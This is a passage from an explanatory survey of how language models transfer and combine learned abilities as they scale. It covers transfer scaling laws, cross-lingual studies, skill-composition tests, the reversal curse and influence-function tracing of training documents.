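Hernandez and colleagues also used the formula to suggest why large models can learn from a few examples in a prompt. They estimated that for a model the size of GPT-3, training on English would be equivalent to training on about 370 million characters of Python, even with no examples in the prompt. Adding 300 characters of examples would multiply this by 2.8. They call the estimate speculative because it extends the formula to models a hundred times larger than theirs and treats examples in a prompt as fine-tuning data.

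### Where earlier training stops helping

The formula fits only when target data is scarce, which the researchers define as less than a tenth of the amount that would bring a model within about 1% of its best possible loss. When target data was plentiful, earlier training sometimes hurt performance. The smallest models, with about a million parameters, did better when trained only on Python than when trained on English first. Small models that started with English did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as they should have needed.

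Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the earlier training seems to leave a small model's parameters in a state that is hard to change. It is a form of negative transfer. They did not test whether better training settings would prevent it, and they think large models may behave differently. Wang and colleagues had already found the same dependence on target data in image recognition.

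Ossification could mislead an investigator who compares only a small and a large model. If both have plenty of target data, training on the source data may harm the small model and leave the large one unaffected. The large model's lead would then seem to come from transfer, even though the source data had only made the small model worse.

The amount of source data may also set a limit. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned 15 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on five sets of data. He fitted the loss with a formula that other researchers had developed for images:

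L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

Here p is the number of training steps before fine-tuning, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the part of the loss that no training can remove. A, α and β are constants, with different values from those in the earlier formula. As p grows, the first term in the brackets falls towards zero and only G remains. Barnett calls G the transfer gap because no amount of general training can close it. Only more fine-tuning data can then reduce the loss.

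The gap was largest, at 2.57, for biographies set in a fictional universe, and smallest, at 0.17, for recent mathematics papers. The first result makes sense because ordinary text contains no facts about these invented people. Other results are harder to interpret. The gap for a house cat's genome was only 0.55, slightly smaller than the 0.60 for a collection of company emails that had been in the model's original training data. Barnett attributes the genome's small gap to its having little structure that a model could learn.

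The values of G cannot be ranked on their own, because the formula multiplies G by a term that differs between the data sets. With 1,000 pieces of fine-tuning data, the gap adds about 0.11 to the loss for both the genome data and the mathematics papers, although G is more than three times as large for the genome. Barnett also used a single model size, since varying it would have cost too much, so the study does not show whether larger models have smaller gaps.

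Both formulas predict loss, but a lower loss does not always improve results on a task. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models on molecules written as strings of symbols and tested them on 36 tasks, such as predicting a molecule's properties. The loss fell steadily with more parameters, more data and longer training. It fell even on the molecules used in the tests.

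Larger models usually did better on the tasks, but increasing the data beyond 2.7 billion tokens improved results little or made them worse. With longer training, performance peaked before the model had finished its first pass through the data. On 26 of the 36 tasks, further training made the model's internal representations less useful to a simple classifier, although the loss continued to fall.

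These models had at most about 200 million parameters, and the experiments on data and training time used one with only 5 million, so the results may not carry over to large language models. The results still show why an investigator should measure the ability itself at each model size, not only the loss. They also suggest that model size predicts transfer more reliably than the amount of source data does.

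### Transfer between languages

Human languages make good source and target tasks because researchers can cleanly add or remove them and test the same ability in each. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, with 774 training runs on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters.

To measure transfer from one language to another, the researchers trained one model on the target language alone and another on equal amounts of both languages. They then compared how many tokens each needed to reach the same loss on the target language:

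score = 2 − (tokens for the bilingual model ÷ tokens for the monolingual model)

Only half of the bilingual model's tokens are in the target language, so if the other language makes no difference, the bilingual model should need twice as many tokens as the monolingual one, and the score is zero. If the monolingual model needs 42 billion tokens and the bilingual model needs 63 billion, the score is 0.5, which means the other language helped. If the bilingual model needs 105 billion instead, the score is −0.5, which means the other language hindered learning.

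In models with 2 billion parameters, pairs such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other. But the average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so most of the benefit went to closely related languages. Across all the pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much it was helped in return. Longpre and colleagues measured fewer than 100 of the 1,444 pairs directly and estimated the rest from fine-tuning experiments.

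Larger models had better scores. The improvement was modest for helpful language pairs, while for conflicting pairs, such as English as a source for Chinese, the harm shrank towards zero. Much of the advantage of size therefore came from reduced interference. This could still explain why a large model succeeds in a language where a small one fails, but it is a weaker claim than Hu's, because less interference from other languages does not necessarily mean that the model uses knowledge learned from them.

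A second formula separates the two effects. Longpre and colleagues fitted the loss on one language in a model trained on K languages in equal shares:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ ÷ N^α + B × K^ψ ÷ D^β

N is again the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the language tested, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The middle term is the loss due to the model's limited capacity, and the last term is the loss due to its limited data. The fitted values were 0.11 for φ and −0.04 for ψ, so going from one language to four raises the capacity term by about 16% and lowers the data term by about 5%. Each language gets less of the model's capacity, but the model also needs slightly less text in each one because some of what it learns from the others transfers.

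As N grows, the capacity term and the penalty both shrink, while the saving in the last term stays the same. If the amount of text per language is fixed, the formula implies that extra languages can harm a small model but help a large enough one. A developer who wants to cover four times as many languages without losing quality needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less for each language.

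*ATLAS* studied loss, whereas *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could solve the same school-level word problems in 15 languages. The problems came from templates with changeable names and numbers, so a model could not succeed by memorizing answers. Native speakers checked the translations. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the results of open language models of different sizes.

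Models did better in languages with more text on the web. For a model of average size, one standard deviation more text multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. For a model one standard deviation larger, it multiplied them by about 1.6, so size narrowed the gap between common and rare languages. A model with 32 billion parameters did about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion did in English.

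Models also did worse in languages whose grammar is far from that of English, and model size had no detectable effect on this gap. If larger models did better in rare languages mainly because they transferred more from English, one might expect them to close this gap too. They may instead have learned more from the small amount of Marathi text in their training data, which would be direct training rather than transfer. Enevoldsen and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because they compared existing models and did not retrain any without a particular language. Research on whether models use the same internal features for different languages may help distinguish them.

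Part of the gap also came from failures to follow formatting instructions. Models had to put the final number in a particular format, and they did so in 94.5% of answers in German but only 77.1% in Marathi. Answers in any other format counted as wrong, even if the arithmetic was right.

#### Many languages or just more data

*Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2025) tests the assumption, common among developers, that training on many languages improves transfer to new ones. In the test task, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. At first, a model fine-tuned on many languages did better on some tests than models fine-tuned on one, but it had trained on 122,400 examples, compared with 15,100 for the English model.

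When the researchers gave each model 8,750 examples, most of the advantage disappeared. They also trained versions of the multilingual model without the test language, because it had otherwise been trained on most of the languages it was tested on. In this fairer comparison, the model fine-tuned only on English did better than the multilingual one in German, French, Hindi and Chinese, though some of the differences were tiny. With Meta's Llama 3, a model fine-tuned on German did best.

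This is evidence against the value of variety in fine-tuning, but not much evidence against transfer itself. The English model got 79.9% of the Hindi questions right without any fine-tuning on Hindi, where guessing would give 50%. All the models had already trained on many languages, so the original source of that ability is still unknown. Differences in the amount of data can also mislead researchers when they compare model sizes. If the larger models in a series also trained on more data, the extra data may explain the growth in transfer.

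### Whether transfer itself can appear suddenly

In the threshold example, the ability appeared suddenly even though transfer grew smoothly. Some researchers have made the stronger claim that transfer itself is absent in smaller models and appears at a certain scale.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind from Meta, reports more than 250 experiments on models trained on mixtures of text, speech, images, code and molecules, all converted into tokens. The paper calls it competition when a model trained on two kinds of data does worse than two separate models, each trained on the same amount of one kind, and synergy when it does better.

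Their formula for two kinds of data starts from the average loss of the separate models. It then subtracts C, the most that the two kinds could help each other, and adds a penalty for competition:

penalty = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the total number of tokens. Synergy begins when C exceeds the penalty. In an invented example where C is 0.10, the penalty might be 0.16 in a small model, 0.12 in a medium one and 0.09 in a large one. Mixing would then raise the loss by 0.06 in the small model and 0.02 in the medium one, but lower it by 0.01 in the large one. Mixing goes from harmful to helpful, even though the change from one size to the next is small and regular.

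For speech and text, the researchers had fitted the formula on models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. It predicted that competition would disappear at about 30 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They trained a model of that size, and it did better than models trained on speech or text alone. This is good evidence that size can turn negative transfer into positive transfer, and that results from smaller models can predict where this will happen. However, the test covered only one pair of data types at one large size. It also gave no sign of a jump, although a researcher who recorded only whether mixing helped would still see an abrupt change from no to yes.

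In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence and the Georgia Institute of Technology asked whether a robot can learn from recordings of people. They used a model that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements, built on a network already trained on images and text.

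The researchers recorded people with cameras on their heads and wrists and reconstructed their hand movements. They then fine-tuned the model on equal parts human and robot data. Each of four tests involved something that appeared in the human data but not in the robot data. For example, the robot data showed eggs being put into cartons, but only the human data showed eggs being sorted by colour.

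| Test | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing unfamiliar objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

According to Kareer and colleagues, the human data helped only if the model had first trained on a sufficiently wide range of robot tasks, places and types of robot. As this earlier training became more varied, the model's representations of human and robot data also overlapped more. The researchers think this overlap makes the transfer possible, but they observed overlap and transfer changing together and did not alter one to see its effect on the other.

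Kareer and colleagues compare their finding with the way larger language models benefit from instructions. However, they varied the diversity of the training data rather than the number of parameters, so the result concerns only one part of scale. It is also a case of one data source making another useful, which a simple ablation could miss. Someone who tested human recordings on a model with narrow earlier training would conclude that robots cannot learn from them.

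A later study shows how easily such gains can mislead. In *Where Do Human-to-Robot Transfer Gains Come From?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on human recordings and then on 20 simulated robot tasks. The network succeeded in 54.3% of attempts after training on 5,000 recordings chosen for their relevance, 53.7% after training on 5,000 picked largely at random, and 50.0% after training on the full set of 40,000. Most of the gain over the full set therefore did not depend on choosing relevant recordings.

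Even these differences may be due to chance. The researchers trained each version three times. Scores with the relevant recordings were 1.3 points higher than with the random ones in the first round, 5.2 lower in the second and 5.8 higher in the third. The 95% interval for the average difference ran from about −13 to +14 points. When Li and colleagues compared their training recipes, every 95% interval for the difference included zero.

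This does not refute the earlier claim. The network had a core of only 12.6 million parameters and was not built on a language model, and the gains that Kareer and colleagues reported are much larger, at 10 to 39 points. The claim that transfer is *absent* below a certain level is more open to doubt. Testing it requires distinguishing a small gain from none, which a few runs at each level cannot do when identical runs differ by several points. To support the claim, a curve with a threshold would have to fit the data better than a smooth one.

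### What correlated benchmark scores can tell

Most researchers cannot train models at several sizes, but they can look up published benchmark scores. Ordinary scaling studies compare three to five models from one family, because families differ in how efficiently they turn computation into ability. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) instead combines many families by describing each model through its published scores.

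*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the method, which starts with a table of 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks. Principal component analysis finds the few combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. Three combinations were enough, so three values represent each model's general capabilities. The last step uses only the weaker models to fit an S-shaped curve relating these values to performance on another task, then extends the curve to predict the stronger models' performance.

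The method predicted performance on several complex tasks, including some from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, more accurately than forecasts based on computation or the number of parameters. An ability may therefore be surprising when plotted against model size but predictable from what weaker models can do, in which case whether it counts as emergent depends on what it is plotted against.

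Scores on different tasks would be correlated even without any transfer, so the three common factors are not evidence that the tasks draw on shared knowledge. A network could have two separate halves, one that learns only French and one that learns only programming. Larger versions would do better at both, so the two scores would rise together almost perfectly across a range of sizes, even though removing the French text would have no effect on the programming score.

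Size is only one possible common cause. Developers who prepare their data carefully tend to do so for every subject, and a model that has learned to handle multiple-choice questions will gain on every benchmark that uses them. Comparing only models trained with the same amount of computation would remove the influence of size, but not of these other causes. For the same reason, a forecast can be accurate without showing where an ability came from.

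Published scores are more useful for deciding what to test. If one model family does much better on a task than expected from its general capabilities, something in its training may be responsible, and an ablation can check the most likely source. The scores alone don't indicate what kind of explanation to look for. In Enevoldsen and colleagues' study, the statistical model predicted that Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, would solve 75% of the problems in English, but it solved 23%. A gap that large could come from the training data or from a failure to give answers in the required format, and reading the answers would be the easiest way to start investigating.

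## Testing whether separately learned skills combine

An ability can also combine skills that a model learned from different kinds of text. The model might solve a problem that needs three such skills even if no training example showed all three together. Combining skills in this way can make performance rise steeply with model size. Suppose the skills succeed or fail independently, and each works half the time in a small model. The model then solves 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the problems. A larger model in which each skill works 90% of the time solves about 73%.

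Success rates multiply here as they do in exact-match scores on long answers, but the factors are skills inside the model rather than tokens in the answer, so partial credit may not smooth the curve. For example, the question of which country the painter of the *Mona Lisa* came from has a one-word answer. If the model gives "Italy" a high probability only when it has both identified Leonardo and recalled where he was from, the average probability of the right answer is already a product of the success rates of those two steps. A continuous metric then rises about as steeply as exact match, so composition could account for some of the jumps that remain after rescoring with continuous metrics.

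Composition also makes data ablations harder to interpret. Suppose that removing one source cuts one of the three skills from 90% to 30%. The large model's score falls from 73% to 24%, so the source seems to account for two thirds of the ability. But removing either of the other two sources could have the same effect, and the three shares would then add up to 200%. If the removal also cuts the skill to a third of its level in the small model, that model's score falls by only 8 points, compared with 49 for the large one. A bigger loss in the large model therefore doesn't prove that it transferred more from that source.

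### Predicting the combined score

To test whether skills combine, an investigator measures each skill alone, multiplies the success rates and compares the product with the score on problems that require all the skills. If the score matches the product, growth in the separate skills is enough to explain the combined ability. A lower score suggests that the model has trouble combining them. A higher score may mean that the skills tend to succeed on the same problems, that the model was trained on the combination, or that it uses a shortcut.

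*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) applies this test to pairs of school-level word problems from GSM8K, in which the second problem requires the answer to the first. A model that solves 90% of the first problems and 90% of the second problems when they are given separately should solve 81% of the pairs. In four model families, the cheaper model did about as well as the expensive one on the original problems but much worse on the pairs. Models with similar scores on single problems can therefore differ in their ability to combine them.

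The product did better on a set of mathematics questions that each require two skills, described in *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024). The paper compares them with ordinary questions covering a similar mix of skills one at a time. Squaring the score on the ordinary questions gives a prediction for the two-skill questions:

| Model | One skill | Predicted for two skills | Measured for two skills |
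|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 29.8% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 44.1% | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.2% | 56.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4 Omni | 80.2% | 64.3% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.4% | 69.5% | 64.8% |

From Mixtral to GPT-4 Omni, the score on single skills rises less than threefold while the score on pairs rises almost eightfold, as expected if single-skill scores multiply. All five models score 1 to 7 points below this prediction on pairs. Combining skills may itself be difficult, or the two-skill questions may be harder in other ways.

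The prediction can fail badly with simple facts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a test of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step chains, such as *Mona Lisa* to Leonardo to Italy. The models answered 119 of the 120 single-step questions correctly, so they should have solved nearly all the chains, but each solved only 11 or 12. They typically stopped halfway, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

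Larger models also fail at this, though less often. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested three models on 360 short chains built from 113 facts that the models could recall reliably. Mistral-7B failed on 16.7% of the chains and Qwen2.5-7B on 10.8%, while Qwen3-8B solved them all. The models are about the same size, so their design or training probably accounts for the difference.

It is therefore safer to treat combining as another factor in the product, with its own success rate. In the three small models, this rate was about 60%. If it rises with model size, an ability could appear in larger models even though smaller ones already have every component skill. A researcher would then have to explain how the larger models learned to combine skills. One possibility is direct practice on multi-step questions.

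### A theory of skill combinations

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, tried to derive the growth of combined skills from the smooth fall in loss. They represent language as a bipartite graph, a network with one set of points for skills, another for pieces of text, and links only between the two sets. Each text is linked to the skills a reader needs to understand it. In their model, every text needs the same number of skills, drawn independently at random from a large pool.

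The theory measures understanding with multiple-choice questions inserted into the text, such as whom a pronoun refers to. A model's competence at a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly in texts that need the skill. Competence at a pair is the same share in texts that need both skills. The argument then has four steps:

1. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody can predict every word. The rest is excess loss. In the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, making both the model and its training text ten times larger roughly halves the excess.
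2. They assume that excess loss closely tracks mistakes on the inserted questions. Tenfold growth then cuts the share of texts the model misunderstands from, say, 10% to 5%.
3. Because each text draws its skills at random, the mistakes cannot pile up on a large share of the skills, whichever texts they fall in. For most skills, the error rate is not far above the overall rate.
4. Now join the texts in random pairs. With 5% of single texts misunderstood, at most 10% of the joined texts contain a mistake, which was the rate for single texts before the model grew. The skills in a joined text can be grouped into random pairs, so step 3 now guarantees for pairs of skills what it previously guaranteed for single skills.

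Each tenfold increase in scale thus doubles the number of skills the model can combine. In Arora and Goyal's illustration, a model trained on 10 billion tokens masters 10,000 skills individually. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens should then be able to combine most sets of eight. Eight picks from 10,000 skills have 10^32 possible outcomes, so the training text could have contained only a tiny fraction of them.

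The conclusion depends heavily on skills being mixed at random. In real text, the skills needed for chemistry occur mostly with one another. A model could make nearly all its mistakes in chemistry without this showing in its overall loss. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, but their theory can't predict how fast the loss falls within each one.

The theory's conclusion also depends heavily on the scaling law. The law describes loss on text the model has not seen. If skills mix at random, most of that text contains new combinations of skills, so a falling loss already implies that the model is getting better at them. The theory calculates how much better, but it doesn't explain how a network improves or define what combining skills means. It predicts gradual improvement rather than sudden jumps.

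Later theories predict a sudden jump in ability by adding structure among skills. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats simpler skills as prerequisites for advanced ones and assumes that a model can combine two skills if a chain of links connects them. In a random network, most points become connected quite abruptly once there are enough links, so the ability to combine skills also appears abruptly. A task that mixes subtasks of different difficulty gives a smoother curve. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) uses similar mathematics and assumes that a model learns each skill independently, which rules out the transfer between skills that an investigator wants to study.

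### Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), including Arora and Goyal, tested the idea in *Skill-Mix*. They drew a small number of skills, k, at random from a list of 101, such as metaphor, red herring and *modus ponens*, along with one of 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing or duelling. A model then had to write a passage on the topic that illustrated all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. Each model had three attempts at each combination, and only the best counted.

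With GPT-4 as the grader, GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of combinations of two skills, 52% of those with four and 29% of those with six. GPT-3.5 earned full marks on 53% with two skills and 8% with four. Most other models almost never succeeded with more than two. Yu and colleagues then made the test stricter by leaving out the 17 most common skills and giving no credit for skills that a passage mentioned by name. GPT-4's score with five skills dropped from 36% to 12%.

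These results agree only loosely with the theory. With two skills, Meta's Llama 2 models improved with size, scoring 5%, 22% and 28% at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. With three skills, however, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 5% and the 70-billion-parameter model only 2%. The experiment could not test the predicted rate, because the models had all trained on the same text and the theory predicts a doubling only when text and parameters both increase tenfold.

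GPT-4's scores fell more sharply than they would have if the skills succeeded independently. If its 94% on pairs means that each skill works about 97% of the time, five independent skills should succeed together about 86% of the time, but GPT-4 achieved only 36%. Skills that have to share a few sentences probably interfere with each other. Yu and colleagues did not report scores for single skills, so nobody can directly compare the combinations with the individual skills.

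Grading was another weakness. GPT-4 gave the largest Llama 2 model full marks on 28% of pairs, but the model gave itself full marks on 90%. Human grading would not have solved the problem, since five researchers who tried it disagreed considerably with one another.

#### Estimating whether the combinations were new

Yu and colleagues also estimated how often GPT-4 could have been reusing passages from its training data. If a skill appears in a fraction p_s of sentences and a topic in a fraction p_t, a collection of L sentences should contain about

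p_s^k × p_t × L

passages with a given topic and a given set of k skills. They put p_s at no more than 0.0144, p_t at 0.0022 and L at 50 billion, based on a public collection of web text. This gives at most 0.07 passages per combination with five skills and 0.001 with six. GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of combinations with five skills in the harsher test, so even if it copied wherever it could, more than a third of its successes must have been new. With six skills, almost all of them must have been.

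The estimate assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. This may not hold in texts such as rhetoric textbooks, which bring many of these skills together. OpenAI had also not published GPT-4's training data. The argument would fail for five skills if that data contained twice as much text as the public collection, but for six skills it would hold even with fifty times as much.

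Direct practice at combining skills can still help a model with new combinations. Yu and colleagues saw early signs that fine-tuning on sample answers raised scores. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) investigates this better by fine-tuning models on texts that combine one to three skills, then testing them with up to five, including skills kept out of the fine-tuning data. If practice helps with those skills too, the model has learned something about combining skills in general, so combining is itself a source task.

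### Whether models learn the parts first

A combined task should be harder to learn than its parts, and researchers can test this on models whose developers published checkpoints. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 53 simple tasks, such as translating a word, forming a plural and writing text in capitals, and 38 composite tasks. They made most of the composites by chaining simple tasks, so they knew which parts each one needed. For example, a model might have to translate "hola" into English and spell the result backwards, giving "olleh". They tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters at intervals during training and recorded when each model first passed a fixed level of accuracy on each task.

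In 54 of 76 cases, the composite passed the threshold no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it passed before one part, and in three it passed before both. The usual order is weaker evidence for composition than it seems, because a product of two success rates can't exceed either rate. Any composite that needs both parts will therefore pass last or tie, whether or not the model reuses the skills it learned separately.

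The three exceptions in which the composite came before both parts all involved giving the first letter. The example of the simple version asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composites start from a single word, so the part may have been harder alone than in combination. The product test has the same weakness if it measures a skill in a different form from the one the combined problem needs.

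Tasks passed the threshold in a similar order across models. Liu and colleagues measured the similarity with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Over 45 pairs of models, it averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 between Amber, trained mainly on ordinary language, and Crystal, trained with an emphasis on code. The mix of training text therefore had little effect on the order, although it may have affected how soon tasks passed the threshold.

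This agreement depends on how learning is defined. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. They reasonably prefer the fixed threshold, because a weak model can reach half of a poor best score without being able to do the task. But a fixed threshold also makes models agree simply because some tasks are easy for all of them and others are hard.

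The researchers then tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task would develop during training. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity as it began its answer, using only prompts it answered correctly. They predicted a composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar averages. Depending on the model, the predictions captured 68% to 84% of the variation in accuracy over time. The best predictions matched the actual curve almost exactly.

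When Liu and colleagues based their predictions only on simple tasks, the predicted curve often had about the right shape, but its level was off by 19 to 32 percentage points on average. Knowing how a model learned the separate skills was therefore not enough to predict how well it would combine them. The method also can't forecast an ability before it exists, because it needs prompts that the model has already answered correctly. The results cover the more predictable cases, since the researchers left out tasks on which accuracy hardly changed. These were mostly composite tasks that involved spelling backwards, on which accuracy stayed near zero.

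### Combining facts from separate documents

Models can combine separately learned facts as well as skills. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a label such as "City 50337". No single document revealed which city it was, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model later named the right city 56% of the time, without seeing any of the distances in its prompt or writing out its reasoning. It also gave the correct local food an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

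This is unusually clean evidence for transfer. The researchers made up the names, so the model could not have known the answers beforehand. They also never trained it on the kind of question they asked, so it had to combine the new distances with geography from its main training. To rule out lucky guesses, they compared its answers with its answers for the other made-up names.

Combining two newly learned items worked less well. In another experiment, the model learned 19 simple functions, such as adding 14 to a number, from examples of inputs and outputs. It could often state the rule in words. But it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when it had to apply one function after another, and by 20 points when it had to add or subtract two functions, even though the researchers had trained it to combine some of the other functions.

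Treutlein and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all of them. On three of these it was no better at the training task itself, so the improvement was in drawing conclusions from what it had learned. This is some evidence that the ability grows with scale. But OpenAI had not disclosed how the two models differed, and Treutlein and colleagues call for experiments within a single model family. They also stress that the results were unreliable for complicated patterns.

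*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) relates these experiments to similar findings. In one, models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour without being trained on descriptions of it. In others, models relied more on facts from sources that had proved reliable elsewhere in the training data. All of these cases involve information that no single training document states.

### The reversal curse

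Models fail completely at other inferences that look much easier. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order. For facts learned with the description first, the largest GPT-3 model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts learned with the name first, the model, when given the description, assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

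The GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters failed to reverse facts learned in training, just as smaller GPT-3 models did, and the failure persisted when the training data included other facts in both orders. This is a counterexample to the idea that larger models will always use related knowledge. The same models can easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so they have the necessary reasoning skill but can't apply it to what they learned in training.

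Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. When asked to name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, it answered correctly 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers could not see the training data and used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in one direction.

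*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the usual explanation for the reversal curse. Training on "A is B" rewards a model for predicting B after A but does not directly reward predicting A after B. Results from other kinds of training support this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) improved performance on reversal tasks by also training models on text with the word order reversed and names left intact.

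A model that passes a reversal test after such training may not have learned to infer one direction from the other. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that the methods worked only when training explicitly made the model predict the item it would later have to name. The models also seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. On that account, the methods work by training the model directly on the reverse task. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) disputes the view that ordinary next-token training can't overcome the problem, and reports success after adding to the training data. Whether this is transfer depends on whether the added data directly trains the model to give the reversed answer.

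The two sets of findings are compatible. Treutlein and colleagues' models could work out a function's input from its output, although they had been trained only to work out outputs from inputs. The researchers suggest that the models could already invert simple functions, whereas nothing in earlier training links an invented composer to an invented piece. Models seem to combine separately learned parts best when they already have a well-practised way of connecting them.

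Putting the relevant facts in the prompt can show where a combination fails. If the model then succeeds, as with reversed facts, it can do the reasoning but can't retrieve the facts in the form it needs. If it still fails, the result is harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 could not identify the unknown cities from up to 200 distances in a prompt, but often could after fine-tuning on about 5,000 distances for each city.

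## Tracing an ability to training documents and internal features

Researchers start a data ablation by guessing where an ability came from, and with hundreds of billions of training tokens to choose from, they can easily guess wrong. They can narrow the search by starting from a finished model and looking for the training documents that most affected an answer, or for the parts of the network that produced it. Neither approach measures transfer directly, but both can suggest what to remove in an ablation, and looking inside the network can also show whether the model handles different tasks in the same way.

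### Estimating the influence of one document

The exact way to find out how much a document contributed to an answer is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for millions of documents would cost far too much, so researchers use an influence function, a technique from statistics. It estimates how the log-probability of the answer would change if the document had slightly more weight in training:

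influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, z is the document, L is the model's loss on it, and f is the log-probability of the answer. ∇ means the rate at which a quantity changes as each parameter increases. H describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the current parameters. Where it curves sharply, moving the parameters would make the model much worse at predicting the rest of its training text, so one extra document moves them very little. Read from right to left, the formula gives the direction in which the document pushes the parameters, how far they move, and how that changes the answer's log-probability.

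Suppose a model has a single parameter. Increasing it lowers the loss on the document at a rate of 0.5 per unit and raises the log-probability of the answer at a rate of 2 per unit, and the curvature is 4. An extra copy of the document raises the parameter by 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125. The log-probability then rises by 2 × 0.125 = 0.25, which makes the answer about 28% more likely. A score of 1 would make it about 2.7 times as likely.

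In a language model, H has a row and a column for every parameter, and there are billions of parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters, but they had to simplify it. They treated the network's layers as independent of one another and searched only a fraction of the training text, so they probably missed some of the most influential documents. They also ignored fine-tuning, although many of the answers they studied came from a fine-tuned assistant.

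Two other simplifications matter more for anyone studying emergent abilities. First, the researchers calculated influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and treated the attention layers as fixed. This method could miss the sudden improvements that Baherwani and colleagues studied, which came with changes in attention. Second, the formula describes a small adjustment to a model that has finished training. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss larger reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits, and an ability may appear during such a reorganisation.

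### What larger models draw on

Grosse and colleagues compared four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most experiments they scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. As a check, they gave the models the openings of famous quotations, and the highest-ranked passages always contained the quotation.

For other prompts, the kind of passage that was influential changed with model size. One prompt was a school-level problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends. For the smallest model, an influential passage came from a legal dispute about the clips on a lift, which shares the word "clips" with the problem but involves no mathematics. For the largest, the most influential passage was a solution to a trigonometry problem, and the next was a calculation of how many friends people in a group have on average.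 Another prompt was a search algorithm in Python with its variables renamed A, B, C and D. An influential passage for the smallest model repeated those letters, while one for the largest was the same algorithm in Java.

The researchers selected these examples, sometimes passing over higher-ranked passages to show a more interesting one. They give a fuller account for a prompt that called for a parody of Canadian politics, describing the top 50 passages for each model. For the smallest model, all 50 contained keywords from the text, such as the name of the band Nickelback. For the largest, the 50 included political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures.

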